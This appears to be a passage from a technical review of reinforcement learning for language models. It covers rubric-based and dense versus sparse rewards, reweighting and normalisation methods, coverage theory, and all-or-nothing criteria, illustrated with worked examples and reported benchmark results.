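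A negative advantage for such a response isn't necessarily a mistake. If a response makes a useful minor point but gets the diagnosis wrong, training should make that response less likely as a whole. The loss is that training also discourages the useful point. (CriPO, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, tries to find the relevant words and correct their advantages separately.)

### Reweighting and separate normalisation

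When much of a rubric's weight has no effect, it can be moved to criteria that the model can currently learn from. Tyagi and colleagues do this with a method called POW3R. After each pass through the data, POW3R measures how much the verdicts on each criterion varied among the responses to a prompt. It compares this variation with the average for other criteria in the same category, such as completeness or accuracy, and gives the criterion a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor changes gradually and multiplies the criterion's weight the next time the prompt comes up. The total weight of each category stays fixed.

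Scores on an unexplored criterion don't vary, so its factor drifts towards 0.67. POW3R therefore lowers its weight, unless every criterion in the category is equally uninformative. This does no harm while the criterion goes unmet. But if a later response meets it, the weight may still be below normal, and the response would then get a smaller bonus. The factor's lower limit of 0.67 keeps the reduction in weight to about a third at most.

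Another approach is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up, as Ichihara and colleagues did for translation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA develop a version of this in *GDPO*. They point out that ordinary GRPO can give the same advantages to quite different groups of responses. Suppose there are two responses and two criteria worth one point each. If one response meets a single criterion and the other meets none, their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). The advantages are the same if the first response meets both criteria. With separate normalisation, they double to +1.41 and −1.41 when the first response meets both.

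Separate normalisation can also create a signal where GRPO has none. Suppose four responses are scored on three criteria worth one point each. Two responses meet only the first criterion, one meets only the second and one meets only the third. Each response scores one point in total, so the GRPO advantages are all zero. Normalising each criterion's scores before adding them gives small positive advantages to the responses that meet the second or third criterion and small negative ones to the other two, because meeting a rarer criterion counts for more.

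An unexplored criterion still gets nothing, because scores that don't vary normalise to zero, whatever weight then multiplies them.

The next table shows the two methods applied to the four-response example, assuming that all four criteria belong to one category and that POW3R's factors have settled at 1.02 for C1, 1.10 for C2 and C3, and 0.67 for C4. The last column is rescaled to the same spread as the others.

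| | GRPO | POW3R | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (meets C1, C2) | +1.61 | +1.57 | +1.65 |
| Response 2 (meets C1, C3) | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Response 3 (meets C2, C3) | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.53 |
| Response 4 (meets C1) | −1.15 | −1.21 | −1.00 |
| Sum for responses meeting C3 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.65 |
| Contribution of C4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither method helps with C4, and C3 remains suppressed under both. POW3R reduces the suppression of C3 slightly. Separate normalisation increases it in this group, because it raises the penalty for being the only response to miss C1, and that response is one of the two that meet C3. Separate normalisation could help with other patterns of verdicts.

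*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also standardises each criterion separately. This can't supply missing behaviour, so the method guides the model on its weak areas while it generates some of the responses.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces adding points with a model from educational testing, in which each criterion has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the level of overall quality that best explains a response's verdicts on all the criteria. A criterion that every response fails enters this calculation, but it can't separate two responses with the same verdicts on all other criteria. A model trained this way met 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more of the hard medical and science criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, perhaps because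 a rare success on a hard criterion counts as strong evidence of quality.

Reweighting improves training, even though it can't directly reach criteria that no sampled response satisfies. Tyagi and colleagues compared the ordinary weighted sum with POW3R on 500 difficult HealthBench prompts, averaging three runs per setting.

| Model | Untrained | Weighted sum | Equal weight per category | POW3R |
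|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Part of the gain comes from giving each category the same total weight. The adaptive factors add 0.8 to 2.2 points. *RuACT* tested its own reweighting method, modelled on POW3R, and found a smaller benefit. Reweighting raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four medical and science benchmarks from 56.5 under GRPO to 57.3, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 45.0 to 45.3. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly lower than with GRPO on both medical benchmarks.

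Liu and colleagues report results for separate normalisation from five runs in which a small Qwen model learned to call software tools. Average accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent under GRPO, and 80.7 per cent of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3 per cent. These tasks have two or three rewards, far fewer than the number of criteria in a typical rubric.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and another, much easier to earn, for length. Cutting the length reward's weight to three-quarters or a half hardly changed how often responses to competition problems ran over the limit, and only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. When the rewards were normalised separately, this rule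 raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although more responses ran over the limit. But when every response to a problem is wrong, the rule sets the length reward to zero as well, so the whole group scores zero.

### What a group of eight can't tell

A criterion that the model meets in one response in five will still go unmet in 17 per cent of groups of eight responses. The counts therefore include both criteria that the model would meet fairly soon and criteria that it would almost never meet unaided.

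*RuACT* reports results for 100 criteria that eight earlier responses had all failed. New responses to the ordinary prompt met the criterion 1.13 per cent of the time. General instructions raised the rate to only 3.38 per cent, but stating the criterion in the prompt raised it to 91.25 per cent. In most of these cases, then, the model could meet the criterion but hardly ever did unless the prompt stated it.

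Xia and colleagues found a lower recovery rate in a harder test. They showed the model its response and the criteria it had missed, sampled four revisions and kept the one with the highest total reward. This revision met 43 to 64 per cent of the missed criteria, depending on the model and subject. The discarded revisions may have met some of the remaining criteria, and other criteria may require knowledge the model lacks.

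There may also be criteria that no training method should be expected to satisfy. Many rubrics are generated from a reference answer, so a criterion can require a detail that the question gives no particular reason to mention. The bicarbonate rubric awards five points for recommending about 150 mEq in the first four hours, and a response that argued well for a somewhat different dose would get none of them. Two criteria can also conflict, such as when one requires a brief answer and another requires a full list of complications. A judge that consistently misreads a criterion will mark it unmet however good the responses are. The published counts don't separate these cases from real gaps in the model's behaviour.

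### What rubrics gain over a pass-or-fail reward

A model can still learn more from a rubric with many unmet criteria than from a single pass-or-fail verdict. If each response has a 10 per cent chance of passing, all eight responses in a group get the same verdict 43 per cent of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. If the rubric instead has five criteria, each met independently by 10 per cent of responses, the chance that all eight responses get the same verdict on every criterion is only about 1.5 per cent. Any particular criterion still goes unmet in 43 per cent of groups, but the prompt nearly always contributes to the update.

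In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. Before training, they sampled a group of eight rewrites for each question and scored the same search results with several rewards. A pass-or-fail reward, based on whether an answer appeared among the top results, varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups. A graded score, which gave more credit for more relevant passages and higher positions, varied within 41.4 per cent. Adding a rubric with four criteria, drawn from experts' comments on about 100 examples, raised this to about 44 per cent.

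Most of the extra variation therefore came from grading the search results more finely, and little came from the rubric. In most groups where all eight rewrites scored the same, the rewrites seem to have succeeded. Bansal and colleagues report that all eight failed in 18.34 per cent of groups under the pass-or-fail reward, which implies that all eight succeeded in roughly three-quarters of groups.

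The rubric made more difference to what the model learned. After training with the pass-or-fail reward, the system found an answer among its top three results for 68.0 per cent of questions. The graded score raised this to 71.9 per cent, the same as searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6 and 74.0 per cent, depending on the rubric's share of the reward. More variation gave the algorithm more groups to learn from, but rewriting the question beat searching with the original only when the reward included the experts' criteria.

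Tyagi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by building two rewards from the same criteria. One gave credit only to responses that met every criterion, and the other was the ordinary weighted sum. They trained three models on HealthBench and three on questions about images. With the all-or-nothing reward, every model finished within 0.2 points of its score before training. The weighted sum raised scores by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

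## Teaching a model a sentence and a maths answer it rarely produces

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) varies how often models produce a behaviour before reinforcement learning, to see how much this starting rate affects what they learn. In one set of experiments, the models had to learn to produce a popular version of a line from the film *Forrest Gump*: "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get".

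The researchers prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models. They left the first unchanged. They tuned the second to produce the line more often, using training text in which 20 per cent of the examples were the line and the rest were other film dialogue. They tuned the third to avoid the line, until it never appeared in 10,000 responses. They then trained all the versions with reinforcement learning, using a sparse reward that was zero unless the response contained the exact line. A response with the line received between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much other text it contained.

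The table shows the percentage of 10,000 responses that contained the line.

| Model | Untouched: before | Untouched: after | Tuned towards the line: before | Tuned towards the line: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |

The versions tuned to avoid the line stayed at zero. Comparing the two versions within a row is most informative because they have the same size and architecture. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, never learned the line without prior tuning, but produced it every time if tuning had first made it common.

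Qwen2-7B's reward stayed near zero for about 40 training steps and then rose rapidly, as one would expect if each success makes the next more likely. If 3.52 per cent of responses contain the line, a quarter of groups of eight responses would include it at least once. At Qwen3-1.7B's rate of 0.48 per cent, 4 per cent of groups would.

Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B's training as a complete failure, but its success rate rose twentyfold, and the run may have been too short. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number, the time needed to rise from a low starting rate $p$ is proportional to $1/p$ under the plain policy gradient, and to $1/\sqrt{p}$ if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a start at 3.52 per cent takes 40 steps, a start at 0.48 per cent would take roughly 290 steps under the plain policy gradient, or 110 with the division. Qwen3-8B,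 by contrast, had no successes in 10,000 responses, so its true rate was probably below 0.03 per cent, and training had almost no successes to reinforce.

### Partial credit for a near miss

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the target. The reward is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer text. The target has 68 characters, so a response that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short and earns 0.47.

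With this reward, the untouched Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 per cent instead of 10.0, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 per cent instead of 0.71. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. Edit distance measures similarity of spelling, so a response can probably score higher by having the right length and some of the right letters, without coming any closer to the film line. An imperfect copy also receives almost the full reward, since one wrong letter lowers it by only 1/68 of the maximum. Clay and colleagues suggest this is why models already tuned towards the line produced an exact match less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

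### A competition problem with five intermediate steps

Their other task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The goal is to count the pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factorises into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$, so either $4x = 3y$, which gives 51 pairs, or $3x = -2y$, which gives 67. The pair (0, 0) is in both sets, so the correct answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

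The sparse reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checked for five intermediate results.

| Intermediate result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sets up a workable algebraic method | 0.05 |
| Finds the correct relations between $x$ and $y$ | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly for at least one relation | 0.15 |
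| Subtracts the overlap at (0, 0) | 0.25 |

The rewards increased to encourage the model to continue after the easy steps. An answer of 117 earned 1 regardless of the steps, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. The judge deducted 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning without progress, and a response lost 0.5 if it didn't put its final answer in the required format.

Clay and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem and sampled 128 responses from each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

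| Version | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned towards the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Untouched | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Tuned to avoid the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the untouched model, the sparse reward raised the number of correct responses from about 5 to 13 out of 128, which could be partly luck. The dense reward raised it to 118. Under the sparse reward, a response that factorised the equation and then miscounted scored the same as one that made no progress. The dense reward gave the first a higher score, so training could make the early steps more common, which made responses more likely to complete the solution. According to Clay and colleagues, the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the derivation they had used for tuning.

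Before training, the models produced the film line at a rate of 3.52 per cent and the maths answer at 3.92 per cent. The sparse reward raised these rates to 99.9 and 10.2 per cent. No single threshold in the starting rate can explain the difference. The film line is the same string of tokens every time, and a model that has begun it can probably finish it from memory. Correct derivations vary in wording and share most of their text with incorrect ones, so each success gives a less precise signal. The tasks also used different models, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

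Because training and testing used the same problem, the 92.2 per cent doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics. The dense reward also required someone to know the solution and the most likely mistake in advance. In this respect it resembles a rubric written from a reference answer.

The model tuned to avoid the answer never gave it, but under the dense reward its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But a wrong answer can earn at most 0.6, either through all five steps or by just answering 118, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two. Once every response in a group earns 0.6, training has no difference in reward to learn from, even though the correct answer would earn 1.

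### The case that training only sharpens the model

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for the sceptical view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

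If training had taught the models to solve new problems, the trained models should have kept their lead. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

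A model could get some answers right by luck in hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level maths problems, the original model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly at least once, and for 24 of those at least one response reasoned correctly. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

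They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, it assigned them probabilities typical of its own more likely responses. A model of the same size trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the original at every number of attempts. So a small model can learn new solutions, but the reinforcement learning runs hadn't produced them.

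Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reaches a similar conclusion about 20 more recent models, all trained from models that already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang divides each improvement in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the original model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5 per cent of these successes.

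Much of the apparent gain came from the trained models giving shorter answers. On one group of problems, they scored 68 per cent with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the original models scored 44 per cent. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80 per cent.

Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at maths when trained on 100 maths problems, even though the rewards did not depend on whether its answers were right. They argue that repeated training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model more consistent in whatever it already tends to do. This helps if its usual answer is correct. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, got worse after similar training, and its score on school-level maths problems fell from 86 to about 32 per cent.

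### Is the sparse reward to blame?

Yue and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers in their maths runs. A problem that the model never solves therefore contributes nothing to the update, so it would be surprising if training had taught the model to solve many such problems. Clay and colleagues argue from this that the limit comes from the sparse reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues partly agree, since they restrict their claim to current methods and name poor exploration as a likely cause.

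But Clay and colleagues' results don't show that a dense reward can teach a model something it couldn't already do. Their largest gains with dense rewards started from success rates of 0.48 and 3.92 per cent. At those rates, a model has a 71 per cent and a nearly 100 per cent chance, respectively, of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so it already had the ability by Yue and colleagues' standard. Where the starting rate was zero, the dense reward failed too.

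*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Its puzzles use a programming language invented for the study, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. The language is based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. One family of puzzles asks for a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

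Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Training succeeded when they used the partial reward as a warm-up and then returned to pass-or-fail. For another 450 steps or so, less than 1 per cent of programs passed. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all the held-out puzzles of this family.

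The size of the batches helps explain the long wait. Each training step used 48 prompts with 16 responses each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, more than half of all steps would include at least one complete success, which is enough for the pass-or-fail reward to start working. The warm-up therefore only had to raise the success rate from practically zero to around this level.

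A dense reward helps only if it can detect progress the model is already making. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small Qwen model to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded unaided. Two of the methods they tried score each step of a response by sampling continuations from that point and checking how often those reach the goal. When no continuation succeeded, every step got the same score, so these dense rewards contained no more information than the sparse one.

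Using stronger models to write the continuations gave many steps a non-zero score, but training still failed, and the model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Training worked, even with the ordinary sparse reward, when an equal number of easier networks with five branches of five nodes was added. Adding networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop, while the harder networks had ten.

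This suggests that a model can also get past the limit by learning from success on different problems. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications that a computer can check. They accepted a specification only if it compiled, passed test cases and satisfied judge models. On 300 problems kept out of training, the trained model solved more than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 85.7 per cent for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed 1 that the starting model solved.

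*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why results differ so much. In experiments that controlled what a model saw at each stage of training, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within the model's reach. Cai and colleagues found that presenting problems in order of difficulty often raised success rates with both few and many attempts, and did so more reliably than standard training.

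The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. Training that rewards only correct final answers usually makes existing abilities more reliable, and most publicly released models fit this pattern. But Sun and colleagues' result is hard to explain this way, and it rules out the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model to produce answers that repeated sampling from the original model would not find.

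### Coverage and the cost of searching

Theorists use the term coverage for how readily a model produces the best responses when sampled. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ of good responses:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

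This is the share of good responses that the model produces at most $1/N$ as often as $\pi$ does, so a low value means good coverage. If $\pi$ always gives the *Forrest Gump* line, it does so about 28 times as often as Qwen2-7B, which produces the line 3.52 per cent of the time, and about 208 times as often as Qwen3-1.7B.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. With a pass-or-fail reward and a number of samples proportional to $N$, the success rate falls short of $\pi$'s by an amount proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. They don't prove the same for GRPO, saying only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

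The "principle" in the title is the further claim that pretraining tends to produce good coverage even though it doesn't directly optimise for it. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token. This loss can add up to a large total over a long response even when coverage is good. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the loss as the training data grows, and that it doesn't necessarily get worse as responses get longer. They assume that good responses to the task already appear reasonably often in the training data, and that some model in the class being trained matches the data exactly.

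A model can have good average coverage and still never produce a particular outcome. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the probability $p$ of a rare outcome by counting examples. If the outcome never occurs in the data, the model gives it a probability of zero, yet $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only $p$, because the outcome accounts for so little of what $\pi$ produces. If a rubric rewarded this outcome, no sampled group would contain it. Clay and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for the coverage principle, but they tested whether reinforcement learning needs coverage, not whether pretraining provides it.

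A theorem about this need comes from Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\phi$ describes each response by $d$ numbers and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This roughly corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. The learning algorithm can find responses only by sampling from such policies. Coverage here is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the starting model's:

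$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The theorem concerns any algorithm that can handle every problem in this class with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ up to some value $C^\star$. Either it asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, or the number of responses it samples is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^\star\big\}$$

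In the proof, a single good response is hidden from the algorithm, and the starting model rarely produces it. The algorithm can find this response by sampling from the starting model about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ times, or by searching through the possible values of $\theta$ for a policy that favours it. The number of attempts the search takes grows exponentially with $d$. This is a worst case, and real tasks usually contain more clues about which responses are good.

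The limit applies to the number of responses sampled, not the number graded. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples many responses but grades one only when it differs enough from those already graded, so the number it needs to grade doesn't depend on coverage. This helps when grading is expensive, but the algorithm still has to sample all the responses. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can guarantee efficiency in both grading and computation if it explores only with policies of the form above. This result covers many proposals that encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the training objective.

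Clay and colleagues' results show that coverage does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will succeed. For the models that started at similar rates, the coverage ratio needed was about 26 for the AIME answer and about 28 for the film line, but with ordinary training on a sparse reward, the models mastered only the line.

### What a dense reward changes

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model chooses correctly half the time at each one. A fully correct solution appears about once in a million responses, but a learner that could check each step would need only about two attempts per step. Foster and colleagues define a coverage coefficient for single steps and show that it can be as low as 2 when the coefficient for whole responses is $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. They also give an algorithm whose computation depends on the single-step coefficient. The algorithm gets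 rewards only for complete responses, but it can return to any earlier point in a response and continue from there. It also requires the best policy to have a simple mathematical form at every step.

Rewards for intermediate steps are a more direct way to get this benefit. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, with these rewards, the difficulty of training can depend on the probability of single tokens instead of the whole response. If the starting model chooses uniformly among $k$ tokens, a particular response of length $N$ has probability $k^{-N}$, but each correct token has probability $1/k$ however long the response is. In some settings, training can then reach responses that the starting model had no realistic chance of sampling.

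The advantage depends on the model being able to reach each step. The untouched model evidently could on the AIME problem. The model tuned to avoid 117 could earn partial rewards up to 0.6, but the remaining 0.4 required an answer it never sampled.

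## Rewards that require several criteria at once

Most of the rubric rewards described so far add up points, so a response that meets seven criteria out of ten earns more than one that meets six. A stricter design pays only for a response that meets all ten. With $n$ criteria of equal weight, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{add}}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(y) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{all}}(y)=\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_j(y)$$

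where $c_j(y)$ is 1 or 0, as before. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a model generates responses in groups of eight, and each response has an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each of ten criteria. The additive reward can be used to compare responses on a given criterion when some in the group meet it and others miss it. This happens with probability $1 - 2\times(1/2)^8$, or in about 99 per cent of groups. The all-or-nothing reward requires a response to meet all ten criteria, which happens with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent. Only about 0.8 per cent of groups contain such a response.

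If the criteria are independent, the joint success rate is the product $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$ of the separate rates. The table shows the joint rate for ten criteria as a model gets better at each of them.

| Rate for each criterion | Responses meeting all ten | Groups with at least one such response | Groups that differ on a given criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% | 94% |
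| 80% | 11% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 35% | 97% | 57% |

The all-or-nothing reward is nearly useless in the first row and works well in the last.

Real criteria are seldom independent. The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all}) = P(c_1)\,P(c_2\mid c_1)\cdots P(c_n\mid c_1,\dots,c_{n-1})$$

Responses meet all the criteria more often when the criteria share a cause than when they are independent. Suppose a model gets a diagnosis right half the time, and meets each of the ten criteria 80 per cent of the time when the diagnosis is right and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Each criterion is still met 50 per cent of the time overall, but 5.4 per cent of responses meet all ten, and 36 per cent of groups contain at least one such response.

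Conflicts between criteria lower the joint rate, which is the share of responses that meet all of them. If one criterion sets a limit of 100 words and another asks for a full list of complications, a model might meet each of them half the time but never both at once. For $n$ criteria, where $p_j$ is the rate at which responses meet criterion $j$, the joint rate is at most the rate of the hardest criterion and at least $\sum_j p_j-(n-1)$. With ten criteria at 50 per cent each, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. At 95 per cent each, at least half of all responses meet all ten.

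Instruction-following tests show roughly how large the effect is. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, averaging about 7.6 criteria each. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct met 79 per cent of the individual criteria on this benchmark and met every criterion in 44 per cent of conversations. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, it would have met every criterion in about 17 per cent of conversations. The actual figure is higher partly because some conversations are easier or have fewer criteria than others.

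### What each reward costs

Suppose a rubric has ten independent criteria, and a model meets nine of them 90 per cent of the time each and the tenth 1 per cent of the time. Under an additive reward, the average reward rises by the same amount whichever criterion's rate improves by one percentage point. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a one-point improvement on the rare criterion raises the average reward 90 times as much as a one-point improvement on an easy one, because improving one criterion helps only when the response meets all the others, and responses seldom meet the rare one.

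Training on the additive reward can therefore settle on a compromise. A response that meets the nine easy criteria scores 0.9, and one that meets the rare criterion but misses two easy ones scores 0.8. If both are in the same group, training favours the first, and over many updates such compromises can displace better responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to giving each criterion a fixed reward, however hard it is to satisfy. For example, when Sun and colleagues rewarded programs for the fraction of tests passed, training stalled while almost no program passed every test.

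The all-or-nothing reward prevents this compromise, but responses rarely receive it. In the example with one rare criterion, only 3 per cent of groups contain a response that meets all ten criteria. If no response meets the rare criterion, the model can still learn the other nine from the additive reward but learns nothing from the all-or-nothing one. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore have been zero for every response to most of the prompts in Xia and colleagues' runs, and unmet criteria may well explain why Tyagi and colleagues' models hardly changed when trained with such a reward.

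### Evidence from instruction-following

Yet the all-or-nothing reward worked best when He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow instructions. They compared it with a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met and with an equal mixture of the two. For each part of their benchmark, the table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
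|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

(The paper gives 55.7 as the mixture's average, but its three scores average 52.8.)

The untrained model already met every criterion in about half of its responses on this benchmark. If its rate on the training prompts was similar, most groups would have contained both successes and failures. The all-or-nothing reward also matches how the benchmark counts success. He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may have been affected more by the judge's mistakes on individual criteria. But the fractional reward gave the best result for instructions from earlier turns.

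*Rubrics to Tokens* repeats the comparison with three smaller models on four benchmarks. On each benchmark's main score, the all-or-nothing reward did better than the additive reward in nine of the twelve cases, usually by less than 4 points. The two largest gaps, of 8 and 10 points, came from a Llama model whose training became unstable with the additive reward.

The same paper tries to make the all-or-nothing reward less sparse by crediting individual words. A second network estimates how relevant each token is to each criterion. Relevant tokens get credit if the response meets the criterion and blame if it doesn't, and the program normalises these scores within a single response. This produces a signal even when every response in the group fails, and it raised the all-or-nothing scores by about 1.6 points on average. But the method can only blame tokens that are in the response, which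 is a problem when the fault is that something is missing. In one of the paper's examples, a response should begin with "My Answer:" but begins with "Answer:", and the network finds almost no relevant tokens. A missing description of an X-ray would cause the same problem.

### Thresholds, required criteria and stages

The mixture from He and colleagues behaves like the additive reward until some response meets every criterion, because until then it equals half the additive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the half. A response that meets all ten criteria scores 0.55 more than one that meets nine, compared with 0.1 more under the additive reward. The reward in the AIME experiment similarly gave partial credit for steps and a jump for the correct answer.

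Another compromise is to apply the all-or-nothing rule to small sets of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria into sets and awards a set's full weight only if a response meets every criterion in it. A criterion that no response meets then blocks credit only for its own set. If a response has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, and the criteria form five pairs, it completes a given pair a quarter of the time, and 90 per cent of groups of eight responses contain at least one that does. With two sets of five, only 22 per cent of groups contain a response that completes a given set.

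Some designs distinguish required criteria from optional ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores criteria from 0 to 1 and computes a weighted sum, but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly satisfied. This prevents good style from making up for a failed essential criterion. The drawback is that when no response even partly satisfies an essential criterion, every response gets zero reward and the other criteria provide no training signal.

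*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead bases the reward on the fraction of required criteria met, with optional bonuses and penalties. Its instruction-following tasks each have 10 to 40 criteria, all required. Even a model that met each of 40 independent criteria 90 per cent of the time would meet them all in only 1.5 per cent of responses, so partial credit is hard to avoid.

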